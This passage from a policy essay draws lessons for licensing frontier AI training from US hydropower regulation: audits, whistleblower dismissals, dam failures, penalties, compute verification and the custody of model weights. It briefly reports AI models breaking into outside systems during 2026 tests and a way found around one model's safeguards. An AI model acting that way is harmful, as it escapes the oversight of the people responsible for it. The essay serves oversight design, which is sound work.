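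The best-documented audit was of the Piney project on the Clarion River in Pennsylvania. The Clarion River Power Company got its licence in October 1922 but did not file its cost statement until April 1930, so licensees caused part of the backlog. The company claimed $11.03 million, and the Commission's accountants, under William King, recommended rejecting $6.21 million of that. TIME's *Utilities No Neckties No Cigars* reported that the rejected items included $144 for neckties and $4,000 for cigars and dinners.

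The neckties were a trivial part of the disagreement. The table shows what the whole disagreement was worth, assuming a regulator allowed a 7% return and half the cost had been written off by the time of a takeover.

| | Company's figure | Accountants' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the project | $11.03 million | $4.82 million |
| Allowed profit per year | $772,000 | $337,000 |
| Price of a government takeover | $5.5 million | $2.4 million |

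The company sued before the Commission could hold a hearing. It argued that nobody needed to settle the cost until the government had a use for the figure, which might not happen for twenty or fifty years. The courts disagreed. On appeal, Robb (1932) reasoned in *Clarion River Power Co. v. Smith* that the Commission had to regulate throughout those years and could not do so intelligently without knowing the cost.

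An AI regulator would have to check claims that a developer has an interest in distorting, such as how much compute a training run used or how a checkpoint scored on a hacking test. If those checks took seven years, the licence would be meaningless. The regulator would have little reason to audit what a model cost, unless a law used spending as a threshold.

### The dismissal of King and Russell

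King and Russell had spent years fighting with Merrill's successor as executive secretary, F.E. Bonner, whom critics accused of being too lenient with the power companies. They took their complaints to a Senate committee, and according to TIME's *Utilities Backfire*, their testimony was largely responsible for the 1930 law that reorganised the Commission.

In December 1930, the new Commission dismissed them both as its first executive act. Only three of the five commissioners took part: chairman George Otis Smith, Claude Draper and Marcel Garsaud. A fourth, Frank McNinch, had not yet taken office. He telegraphed his surprise from North Carolina, because the others had promised to make no personnel changes until January.

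Senator Thomas Walsh of Montana called the dismissals the "punishment of two devoted public servants" whose worst fault was too much zeal. Smith replied that he had acted "for harmony", complaining that the rival employees had been insulting each other to their faces. He believed that Congress wanted a fresh start, and he promised that the Commission would protect the public just as well without the dismissed employees.

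Smith's account has some support. The Commission dismissed Bonner too, although he was already resigning. The commissioners were also fairly tough on the companies afterwards. In April 1931 they refused the Appalachian company the lighter licence it wanted for its New River dam, and they defended King's audit of Piney in court until they won. If they had fired King to please the industry, dropping that case would have been an obvious next step.

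Even so, two officials had told Congress about problems at their agency and had lost their jobs within a year. Whatever Smith's motives were, other employees could conclude that doing the same would put their own jobs at risk. The law also gave King and Russell little protection. The Department of Energy's copy of the amended Act lists their posts, solicitor and chief accountant, among the senior posts that the Commission fills itself, and places only the "other officers and employees" under the civil service laws.

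### The Senate tries to take back its vote

The Senate had confirmed Smith on Saturday 20 December 1930 and then gone home for the holidays. Its rules allowed a senator to ask for a new vote within the next two days of executive session. The Senate normally waited for that period to end before telling the President about a confirmation, but this time it ordered that Herbert Hoover be told immediately. Hoover signed Smith's commission and Smith took the oath on Monday 22 December.

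When the senators returned on 5 January, they voted to reconsider and asked Hoover to send back the paperwork. He refused, writing in *Message to the Senate Refusing to Return Senate Resolutions* (Hoover, 1931) that the Senate could not remove an official "under the guise of reconsideration of his nomination".

The Senate voted again anyway on 4 February, and Smith lost, 33 to 40, according to Voteview's *71st Congress > Senate > Vote 409*. Voteview also records that Draper, who had joined in the dismissals, won his vote, 39 to 36. The Senate then asked for a court case to test Smith's right to the office. The Justice Department had already sided with Hoover, so the Senate had to hire its own lawyer, John W. Davis, the 1924 Democratic presidential candidate.

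Davis argued that the rules plainly allowed reconsideration after the President had been notified, since they provided for asking him to return the notice. Smith's side asked why the Senate would rush a notice to the President if he could not act on it. In *United States v. Smith* (1932), the Supreme Court gave weight to the Senate's reading of its own rules but found it strained. The Court held that an order to notify the President at once naturally means that the appointment can go ahead. It did not decide whether the Senate could write a rule that clearly reserved the right to reconsider.

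Smith kept his job after a dispute that lasted almost a year and a half. The case did not settle whether he should have dismissed King and Russell, because the only legal question was about the Senate's rules. Senators had no direct way to protect the two employees, so they had tried to remove the chairman instead.

### What CAISI would need

CAISI has some of the early Commission's weaknesses. It is a small unit inside a department with other priorities, and it depends on cooperation that companies can withdraw. In August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. Participation in the federal government's 30-day review is also voluntary. King had an advantage here, because the 1920 Act required licensees to give the Commission free access to their contracts, engineers' reports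 and accounts.

For fiscal year 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute. If a technical specialist costs the government $300,000 a year with equipment and overheads, that would pay for 33 people. CAISI's funding may well have grown since, but licensing would need a good deal more. Here is a rough estimate for five frontier developers that each start a new run every six months:

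| Work | Staff |
|---|---|
| Reviewing plans, inspecting security and testing checkpoints (12 people per developer) | 60 |
| Designing tests for all developers | 40 |
| Law, management and administration | 20 |
| Total | 120 |

At the same cost per person, this comes to $36 million a year, excluding the chips the tests run on. Each developer's share would be $7.2 million, about 0.1% of the estimated value of the hardware at Colossus.

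Hiring qualified staff for an AI regulator would be harder than funding it. In 1930, when a commissioner earned $10,000, King earned $7,500 and Russell $8,000. Those were good salaries, and an accountant could learn to audit a power company without having worked for one. The standard federal pay scale now tops out just under $200,000, and leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times that. Much of the relevant knowledge also exists only inside those companies.

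Congress has let bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission pay above the standard federal pay scale, and it could do the same for an AI regulator. Some people will also accept less money for work they think is important. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

A small group of specialists is easily depleted, though. In 1974 Congress amended a civil service pay law and accidentally gave the Commission's judges a reason to retire. Moler and colleagues recount that six of the 18 left while the Commission had a large backlog of natural gas cases.

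The workload can also jump. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled that the Commission had to regulate gas producers' sales as well as pipelines. By the following June it had received 10,978 rate filings and 6,047 applications from producers, although its budget had shrunk. In 1960 the Commission calculated that even with three times the staff, it would not catch up until 2043. It gave up judging producers one by one and set rates for whole regions.

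Something similar could happen to an AI regulator if better algorithms forced it to lower its compute threshold. The regulator could check ten runs a year individually, but probably not a thousand. For smaller runs, it would need general rules on security and testing that it could enforce by spot checks.

### Public testers or private ones

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, while MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers. The White House has so far settled for auditors that the companies hire themselves. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety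 controls by the end of January, so an auditor starting in December may have no final standards to audit against.

Private testers can pay market salaries and expand quickly, and several firms may find problems that a single agency would miss. But a tester that wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client.

The best evidence on this comes from a field experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions, and they chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team check some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that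 a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions.

A model's hacking ability is harder to measure than smoke, so rechecking an AI auditor's work would take more skill. But the incentive is the same, and licensing auditors does not remove it, because developers who can choose among licensed auditors will tend to choose lenient ones. The regulator should assign the auditor, collect the fee from the developer and repeat a sample of the tests with its own staff.

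Some of the work should stay entirely with the government. Tests for biological weapons skills may use classified information, and someone who answers to the public should make any decision to halt a run. Government evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its views, so the regulator should move them to a different developer every year or so.

### Would the companies capture the regulator?

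The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often end up controlling their regulators. Each company has far more at stake in a decision than any member of the public does, and will spend heavily to influence it. Officials may also hope to work in the industry later. The risk looks serious for AI, where about five companies would supply most of the license applications and technical knowledge, and many of the best jobs.

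Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the Food and Drug Administration, has shown that regulatory capture is harder to prove than people assume. *Protection without Capture* (2004) models a regulator that learns about a product over time and approves it once confident enough. Such a regulator tends to approve products from familiar companies sooner because it starts out knowing more about them. An outsider would see large companies getting quick approvals and suspect favouritism, even if nobody had influenced the regulator. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Carpenter and Moss therefore ask critics to show that policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry intended and caused the shift.

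The dismissals of 1930 do not meet that test. Senators suspected that the power companies had benefited, but the Commission later decided against the companies in at least two important cases. The 1920s are a better candidate, given Bonner's reputation for leniency. However, a commission that met for five hours a year could have neglected the accounts even without pressure from the industry.

*Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter's history of the FDA, also suggests an opposing pressure. Approving a drug that later kills people is a visible disaster, while the patients harmed by a delay are hard to identify, so an agency that values its reputation has reason to be cautious. An AI regulator might be similarly cautious after a serious incident. Until then, it would hear mostly from developers complaining about delay and officials worried about China.

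Carpenter is cautious about copying the FDA for AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argued that approval works best when the product is well defined and experiments can reveal its dangers, and that frontier models meet neither condition well. This gives the regulator another reason to concentrate on security and containment.

### Four protections

Dam owners pay FERC's costs, but Congress sets its budget, so an owner cannot reduce the agency's funding by refusing to pay. The FDA's arrangement is riskier. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees in return for review deadlines, and the agency renegotiates this arrangement with the industry every five years. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, although FDA officials disputed some of the data. An AI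 developer's fee should depend on its size and should be the same whether the regulator approves or refuses its training runs.

*Independent appointment.* Full-time commissioners with fixed terms clearly improved on three busy cabinet secretaries, but presidents have found ways around fixed terms. *Appointments of Commissioners* recounts that President Coolidge asked a member of the Tariff Commission for an undated letter of resignation as a condition of reappointment. Vague drafting also causes trouble. When the Justice Department considered whether a president could demote the Power Commission's chairman, it concluded only that courts would "probably, but not certainly" allow it. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals in court. Congress should still give AI commissioners fixed terms, but it should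 not count on those terms to keep the commissioners independent.

Publishing staff recommendations is easy to adopt as a protection and does not depend on who the commissioners are. The Commission followed a useful practice in the Piney case, when its accountants sent the company their findings with a warning that these were not yet the Commission's decision. An AI regulator should publish the staff's recommendation beside the final ruling, leaving out security details. If the commissioners approved a run that their own testers wanted to stop, the public would know, and the commissioners would have to explain why.

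The heads of testing and security should have their own fixed terms, and the commissioners should have to give written reasons to a neutral board before dismissing them. King and Russell could then have made their case to a board with the power to reinstate them. The rules should protect staff from retaliation for testifying to Congress, but not from dismissal for incompetence.

People who work for the developers need protection too. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being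 told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. A company needs to keep some information secret, even from an evaluator it trusts, but an evaluator can learn little from employees who are afraid to answer questions. A training licence could reduce such disputes by naming the evaluators and listing what the developer's staff may tell them. It should also let any employee report a safety concern directly to the regulator, without asking the company first.

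## Inspecting projects and enforcing the licence

FERC's engineers inspect a dam during construction and for the rest of the licence. In fiscal year 1993, according to GAO, they made 429 construction inspections and 1,347 operational ones. They inspected the average project about every 18 months, and the roughly 900 high-hazard projects every year. On a typical visit, an inspector looks over the dam with someone from the company, reviews the maintenance and emergency plans, and discusses what needs fixing. At high-hazard projects, an independent consultant must also carry out a fuller engineering inspection every five years.

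FERC made only about 40 unscheduled inspections a year, and only a third of those were random. There were 1,670 projects, so the owner of one could expect a random visit about once every 125 years. FERC's deputy director of dam safety still considered unscheduled inspections an effective deterrent, because one could come at any time.

GAO's 1988 audit *Energy Regulation* found that engineers did not follow up consistently when owners filed documents late, and that FERC's compliance database contained errors. By 1994, GAO judged both the inspections and the database adequate.

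### Orders, fines and revocation

For its first 66 years, the Commission depended on the courts to punish a licensee. Under section 26, which dates from 1920, FERC can ask the Attorney General to sue a licensee who breaks the terms of a licence. The court can order the licensee to comply, or revoke the licence and sell the project. The buyer takes on the old licensee's rights and duties.

Congress added section 31 in 1986 so that FERC could act without going to court first. It now has three main powers:

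- It can order an owner to comply, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.
- It can fine an owner up to $10,000 a day, before inflation, for violating the licence, the regulations or a compliance order.
- It can revoke the licence if the owner knowingly violates a final compliance order. The owner must first have had a chance to challenge the order in court and a reasonable time to obey it.

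FERC cannot impose a fine where it orders revocation, so it has to choose between them.

The maximum fine, adjusted for inflation, is $28,618 per violation per day (eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*). It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented publication of the price index that agencies use to adjust fines (Federal Register (2026)). The maximum is about 55 times higher, at $1,584,648 a day, for violations of a different part of the Federal Power Act, which covers interstate electricity sales (U.S. Code's *Enforcement of certain provisions*), so a company can be fined much more for breaking a market rule than for neglecting a dam whose failure could kill people.

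FERC seldom seeks the maximum fine. The owner of a 500-kilowatt plant at Cranberry Lake, New York, put off known safety repairs for years and then lost its rights to the property. FERC could have fined it $23,607 a day for 88 days, or $2,077,416. It proposed $600,000 and said it might subtract the cost of repairs if the owner could regain access to the site, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Proposes Penalty for Hydro License Violation* (2021). FERC imposed the $600,000 fine the next year. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Issues Penalty for Hydro License Violation* (2022) called such penalties uncommon.

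GAO's figures for the early years of section 31 show how few cases ended in punishment:

| What FERC did | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated allegations | Fiscal years 1989–1993 | 1,268 |
| Found violations | Fiscal years 1989–1993 | 613 |
| Issued compliance orders | Fiscal years 1988–1993 | 133 |
| Imposed fines | 1986–1993 | 31, totalling almost $3.7 million |
| Ended licences | 1986–1993 | 8, of which 4 by agreement |

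Few fines could be a good sign if owners fix problems when FERC asks them to. Violations fell by 45% over those five years while the number of projects hardly changed. But punishment was slow. Half of the 31 fines took 26 months or more from the allegation to the final decision, and four of the eight licence cases took six years.

Safety cases also seldom led to fines in later years. GAO's *Dam Safety* (2018) reports that from 2013 to 2018, FERC imposed one fine for a safety violation and issued safety-related compliance orders at eight other projects. FERC officials said that they try to help owners comply before forcing them to, and that owners resolve most safety problems within a month.

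### Dams without a licence

There seems to be no published account of how FERC finds unlicensed dams that need a licence. In the court cases described earlier, the Commission already knew about the dam and was arguing with its owner about the law. The Edenville Dam in Michigan dates from the 1920s, and its owner said it had produced electricity continuously before it came under federal jurisdiction in 1998. A dam with a large lake behind it is easy to find, so legal uncertainty or lack of attention probably explains its seventy years outside the federal system better than concealment does.

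Section 31's fines apply only to holders of a licence, permit or exemption. Against anyone else, FERC can ask a court for an injunction (OpenJurist's *16 U.S.C. § 825M*). An AI law should instead reserve its heaviest penalty for training without a licence. Otherwise, a developer could reduce its exposure to penalties by never applying for one.

An unlicensed training run is harder to spot than a dam, but it still needs tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A regulator could compare chip sales and large new power connections with its list of licensed sites, and visit any site it could not explain. S. 2938, as published on LegisLetter, would take a step toward this by requiring the Energy Secretary to propose automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing as part of a permanent system.

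### Edenville

At the Edenville dam, FERC tried nearly everything section 31 allows. The Michigan Court of Claims' *Opinion and Order on Liability* (2026) describes the case in detail. The dam's spillways could pass only about half of the probable maximum flood, while FERC required a high-hazard dam to pass all of it. FERC raised the problem with one owner in January 1999. Boyce Hydro took over the licence in 2004 and promised to build a new spillway that year.

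Boyce never did the work. FERC held meetings and granted extensions for 13 years, while Boyce said it could not afford it. In June 2017 FERC issued a 52-page compliance order, and in November it ordered Boyce to stop generating electricity. Boyce replied that this would cut off its income. FERC let it continue until March 2018, after Boyce promised to set aside half of the proceeds for repairs. In September 2018 FERC revoked the licence, noting that "we do not often revoke a license".

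Michigan took over 15 days later. It required the dam to pass only half of the probable maximum flood, so the dam might now comply. The state's engineers had asked FERC for its inspection records three days after the revocation, but they waited nearly four months for them. In the meantime they visited the dam and saw no sign that it was about to fail. Boyce's consultant calculated that the dam met the state's standard, but an inspection the state later commissioned found that it did not.

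On 19 May 2020, after heavy but not extreme rain, the lake rose three feet above its previous record level. Part of the earth embankment collapsed within seconds, and the flood destroyed Sanford Dam downstream. About 10,000 people had to leave their homes (FERC). Nobody died, largely because a county emergency manager distrusted the reports from the dam and ordered an evacuation the night before.

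The dam failed without water ever going over the top, which was the danger FERC had spent two decades on. *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022) traced the collapse to loose sand that the builders had left in the embankment in the 1920s. Loose sand that is full of water can suddenly lose its strength and flow like a liquid. Test borings had repeatedly found loose sand, but engineers had checked the stability of only two cross-sections of the 6,000-foot embankment, neither of them in the part that failed. Boyce could have afforded to strengthen the slope, though not to build the spillway.

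FERC was still right to demand a bigger spillway, which would have kept the lake lower and almost certainly prevented the collapse that day. But every penalty it could impose reduced the income of an owner that already lacked the $5 million to $10 million for the work. The investigators concluded that revoking the licence "did not reduce the risks". FERC could not order the owner to breach the dam (cut it open and drain the lake) except in an emergency. Michigan could, but it was still studying the dam.

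House (2022) reported in Bridge Michigan that the investigators thought, with hindsight, that FERC should have kept the licence in force and worked out a plan with Boyce and the Four Lakes Task Force, which represented lakeside property owners. That might have failed too, since 14 years of working with Boyce had produced nothing. But the Task Force was arranging to buy the dams when the storm came, and it could draw on local money to repair them. Section 26 might have led to a similar result sooner, because a court could have sold the dam to a buyer who had to meet the licence's conditions.

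The largest fine came after the disaster, in April 2021, when FERC fined Boyce $15 million over its three other dams, partly for failing to start a forensic study that FERC had demanded after the collapse (*Order Assessing Penalty*, 2021). Bridge Michigan pointed out that the fine covered what Boyce did after the disaster, not its years of ignoring safety concerns. Edenville itself was no longer under FERC's jurisdiction. Commissioner James Danly stressed that the fine must not take money from the flood's victims (*Commissioner James Danly Statement*, 2021). Boyce lost the three dams in condemnation and bankruptcy proceedings, and FERC terminated those licences too. Thousands of property owners sued the state, but in April 2026 the Court of Claims ruled that the state was not liable, partly because it had not controlled the dam.

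### Taum Sauk

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri, the subject of the 1965 ruling on power sales across state lines, failed for a different reason. On 14 December 2005 its operator, AmerenUE, overfilled the mountaintop reservoir. Water spilled over the wall and broke it, releasing about 1.3 billion of the reservoir's 1.5 billion gallons (ENR's *Utility Settles for $10 Million*). The flood injured nine people.

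FERC's investigators found that the sensors measuring the water level had come loose and were reading too low. According to Water Power Magazine, AmerenUE knew this and had adjusted its instruments, but had not repaired the sensors or told FERC. ENN's *Ameren to Pay Largest Fine in FERC History for Missouri Reservoir Collapse* reported that the company had known of critical problems for months and kept the plant running because of the cost of closing it.

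AmerenUE settled with FERC by agreeing to pay $15 million and set up a new safety programme (FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2006)). Of the $15 million, $10 million was a penalty and $5 million was for improvements in the area. The company also had to appoint a chief dam safety engineer. It later agreed to settle its liability for the damage with Missouri for up to $177.35 million (Ameren), far more than the federal penalty.

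More frequent inspections might not have prevented this. An inspector who looked at the control room's display would have seen a safe water level. FERC would have needed either its own sensor or an owner willing to report that the existing ones were faulty.

### Oroville

California's state government owned Oroville Dam and had money to maintain it, and FERC inspected it repeatedly. While FERC was considering a new licence in 2005, outside groups submitted studies questioning the spillway's capacity. According to GAO, FERC reviewed them and relied on a 2004 study to conclude that the spillway would work as designed even in the probable maximum flood. The spillway failed in February 2017 during a much smaller flood.

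An independent team traced the causes to the dam's design and construction in the 1960s, though some of the original records were missing. The team also found that FERC's reviews varied in thoroughness and tended to resemble earlier reviews instead of starting afresh. If an early reviewer accepts a mistaken assumption about the rock under a spillway, later reviewers who build on that work will probably accept it too, and they cannot check it by visual inspection because concrete covers the rock.

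### The wider record and the new rules

The failures at Taum Sauk, Oroville and two of Boyce's dams were unusual, given that FERC oversees more than 2,500 dams. There seems to be no published failure rate that would show whether FERC's dams are safer than similar dams under state control. GAO examined the records of 42 of FERC's dams in 2018 and found that FERC staff had generally followed their inspection guidance, although Oroville is evidence that following the guidance is not always enough.

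After the spillway failure at Oroville, FERC looked for similar spillways elsewhere and found 27 with safety concerns of varying seriousness. It already had inspection reports on the dams it licensed but had never analysed them together, partly because its staff recorded problems in different ways and in different systems. GAO recommended that FERC record problems in a standard way and look for risks across all the dams, and FERC agreed.

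Since April 2022, FERC's rules for independent consultants have also required comprehensive reviews. According to France and colleagues, reviewers should revisit the original design and construction, examine the dam's operation and repairs, and check whether old calculations cover the conditions it could face, without relying on earlier conclusions. State regulators oversee more than 90% of American dams, and most of these regulators still rely on physical inspections. A dam that loses its federal licence may therefore move to a weaker system just when its condition is worst.

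An AI regulator could use the same method. Once a year, a team that has never worked with the developer and has not read earlier inspection reports should try to break out of the developer's test network and steal its model weights. If the team finds a flaw, the regulator should check every other licensed developer for it within days. In the summer of 2026, several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests, so a flaw at one developer may well exist at another.

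### Penalties in the AI bills

Some of the AI bills in Congress have much larger penalties than the Federal Power Act:

| Rule | Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 31 | Violating a dam licence | Up to $28,618 a day |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Refusing to take part in federal testing, or deploying a model without doing so | At least $1 million a day |
| Kill-switch bill (July 2026) | Not complying with the kill-switch requirement | Up to $2 million a day |
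| Kill-switch bill (July 2026) | Disobeying a shutdown order | Up to $20 million a day |
| Sanders-Casar bill (September 2026) | Breaking or evading the ban or pause | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies |

The kill-switch bill, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). The SAFE AI Act and the July version of the FRONTIER Act also include powers to halt or suspend a model.

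An emergency power has to work faster than section 31. FERC revoked Edenville's licence 15 months after its compliance order, long enough for fifteen 29-day training runs. An AI regulator should be able to stop a run first and hold the hearing within a week, as in the draft licence above.

The summary of Sanders and Casar's bill compares its prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Prison would deter executives who might treat a fine as a business expense. But officials may hesitate to use such a drastic penalty, as FERC hesitated to revoke licences, so the law also needs milder ones. A "corporate death penalty" usually means forcing a company to dissolve. If the company held the weights of a dangerous model, dissolving it would repeat the mistake at Edenville, because the hazard would remain without the organisation responsible for it.

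### A fine against the value of a finished run

Suppose the regulator orders a developer to stop a training run with 30 days left, and the developer finishes it anyway. The fine would be:

- about $860,000 at the dam rate
- at least $30 million at S. 2938's rate
- up to $600 million at the kill-switch bill's rate for disobeying a shutdown order

If the developer stopped training, its hardware would still lose about $3.8 million in value a day, or $115 million in 30 days, at the depreciation rate assumed earlier for Colossus. Unless the developer had other work for the chips, paying S. 2938's minimum fine would be cheaper than leaving them idle.

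The developer would also count what the finished model is worth. A fine is large enough to deter a purely profit-seeking company only if:

chance of being caught × daily fine × days > gain from finishing

Suppose the gain is $1 billion, a tenth of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year. If the chance of being caught is one half, the fine must exceed $67 million a day, more than three times the kill-switch bill's maximum. S. 2938 would allow a fine that large because it sets a minimum and no maximum, but a developer could not be sure a court would impose one.

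Two changes would help more than raising the daily rate. Congress could set the fine as a share of the developer's revenue, so that the fine grew with the likely gain. It could also forbid the developer to release or use any model trained in violation of an order, which would remove most of the reason for finishing the run. Enforcing that ban would require detecting secret internal use, so the regulator would still need good inspectors.

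### Checking compute, tests and a halt

Annual visits would be too infrequent for a training run that lasts a month. An AI inspector would need to be at the site or receive data from it continuously. As at Taum Sauk, some of that data should come from instruments the developer does not control.

To check the compute, the inspector could start with the electricity meter. At 1,000 watts a chip, the 69 million chip-hours in a 10^26 FLOP run use about 69 gigawatt-hours, so a licence for 6 × 10^26 FLOP would allow roughly 415 gigawatt-hours. If the chips used 70 gigawatt-hours more than the developer's records accounted for, the developer could have hidden a second run of 10^26 FLOP. The meter cannot show what the chips were doing, and newer chips do more operations with the same electricity, so the inspector would also need a list of the chips and records of the jobs they ran.

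The developer's training records could be false, so the inspector should repeat some of the training. The developer would save the weights at regular points, along with the data and code it used between them. The inspector would load one saved copy, run the training to the next point, and compare the result with the developer's. The results would seldom match exactly, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently, but a fabricated record should differ much more.

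If the developer divided its run into 10,000 segments and falsified a tenth of them, checking 10 random segments would have about a 65% chance of finding a false one, and checking 20 would have about an 88% chance. For a 10^26 FLOP run, checking 20 segments would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about six days on 1,000 chips. A regulator could afford this, but it would be too slow to stop a short run in progress unless checking started in the first week.

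It is easier to confirm that the developer ran its safety tests. The inspector mainly has to guard against the developer testing a weaker model than the one it is training. When the developer saves a checkpoint, its system can calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and send it to the regulator. The inspector would check that the tested copy has the same fingerprint, then repeat a random sample of the tests.

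Fingerprints would also help enforce a halt. The inspector would record the fingerprint of the latest checkpoint and confirm that the site's power use fell. When the regulator allowed a restart, the developer would have to begin from the same checkpoint. If the chips did other work during the halt, the inspector would need to check those jobs too. These checks would not reveal a copy still training at another site.

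A developer will sometimes notice a fault before an inspector does. The licence should require it to report a broken meter, a missing log or a failed alarm within 24 hours, and to stop the run if it cannot repair the fault within a day. AmerenUE might have broken such a rule as it broke others, but the regulator could then punish the failure to report without waiting for an accident.

### Revoking a licence after training

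Ending a licence can leave the hazard in place, as it did at Edenville. Even when an owner gives up a licence voluntarily, FERC's rules are unclear about the duty to file a plan to decommission the dam, according to *Removing Obstacles to Dam Removal in the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Regulation*. If a regulator revoked a training licence after the run, the developer would still have the weights.

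Revocation should therefore end the developer's right to train or use the model but not the developer's safety duties. The developer would have to keep guarding the weights, admitting inspectors and reporting incidents until the regulator confirmed that no copy of the model remained. The regulator that revoked the licence should also continue to oversee the developer. If another agency must take over, it should receive the complete file first.

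The safest first step is usually secure custody of the model's weights. The developer would collect every known copy, encrypt one, store it offline and erase the others. The developer and the regulator could each hold one part of the key, so that neither could open the file alone. Storage would be cheap, because a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A file that small is also easy to steal, so it would need strong physical protection.

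Deleting the weights is more final, but the regulator should not require it first. Investigators might need the weights to find out what went wrong, and a court might later decide that the revocation was unlawful. An inspector can watch the developer erase the copies on listed machines but cannot prove that nobody made another. The regulator could compare the transfer records with the list of machines, then require deletion once the investigation and any appeal are over.

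Cutting off a widely used model at once could harm its customers. The regulator could instead let existing customers keep using it for a few months, without its most dangerous functions, while they switch to another. This would work only if the developer could enforce the restrictions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

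A forced sale, as under section 26, would make sense only if the problem was the developer and not the model. A careless company might have a fairly safe model that a better-run company could take over, along with all the licence's conditions. Selling a dangerous model would only transfer it to another company, probably one of the developer's few large competitors.

A developer that has lost its licence may be close to bankruptcy, as Boyce was, and may dismiss the people who guard the weights. Before training starts, the regulator should collect a deposit large enough to pay for several years of custody and inspection. If the developer failed, the regulator could take over storage of the weights without waiting for Congress or a bankruptcy court to find the money.

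## Licensing something that can be moved and copied

A dam takes years to build, is visible to anyone, and stays where it was built. Stolen drawings would not be enough to copy it, because the builder would still need a river valley and a great deal of concrete. When the Commission refused to license a dam on the Namekagon River in 1953, the developer could not build the same dam somewhere else. Control of the site let the Commission regulate a project for as long as the dam stood.

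AI has no equivalent of a dam's site. A developer can train in another country or spread one run over several sites. Anyone who obtains the finished weights can copy them, change the model, or use it to train others. Some of these facts weaken a rule that requires approval before training, while others cause trouble only once there is a model. Some people conclude that licensing AI is pointless because it isn't tied to a site, and they tend to treat these separate facts as a single problem.

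### Copying a finished model

Approval before training still works for a model that can be copied, because there is nothing to copy until training starts. Once copies exist, a regulator can cancel the licence but cannot recall them. A thief also gets the model without needing a training licence, so the security conditions have to apply from the first day.

A developer can also release a model's weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models on average. In late 2026 the leading ones are Chinese and still some months behind. If a licensed American model has a dangerous ability, an open-weight model that no American regulator approved may well have it within a year.

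Training licences would therefore give only temporary protection. Even a few months can be valuable, for example if software companies use them to fix the flaws that a new model can exploit. People who obtain the weights may also be unable to use them on a large scale. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that this takes specialised chips, which are mostly in large data centres and cost more than most people can afford.

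Publishing a model's weights is the only kind of release that nobody can undo. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours. A regulator should therefore ask for much stronger evidence before it allows publication.

### Changing a model or using it to train another

Approval before training is less effective because a model can be changed later. A licence can deal with the developer's own changes by covering fine-tuning and requiring approval for a new training method. But it does not bind other people, who can fine-tune the model with a tiny fraction of the original compute once the weights are public. The regulator can only assess, before allowing publication, what the model could do after someone had tried to remove its safeguards.

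Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is another problem for compute thresholds. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting the compute of the larger "teacher" model as well. New York's law originally covered some distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 dropped them, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

Counting the teacher model's compute works if one company owns both models. A company that distils a competitor's model usually doesn't know how much compute the competitor used, but it knows which model it is copying, so its application should name that model.

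### Training across several sites

Chips training a model have to exchange results several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, so developers have traditionally put them all in one data centre. The difficulty of finding several gigawatts of power in one place is now pushing developers to spread the chips across sites.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed from decentralised training, which people often confuse in policy debates. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. Decentralised training uses chips that many people contribute over the internet, and in its purest form nobody is in charge.

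In both, each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites periodically combine their copies. Newer techniques have cut the necessary communication by a factor of up to 500. A start-up trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on chips on several continents, and the sites combined their copies only once every 38 minutes.
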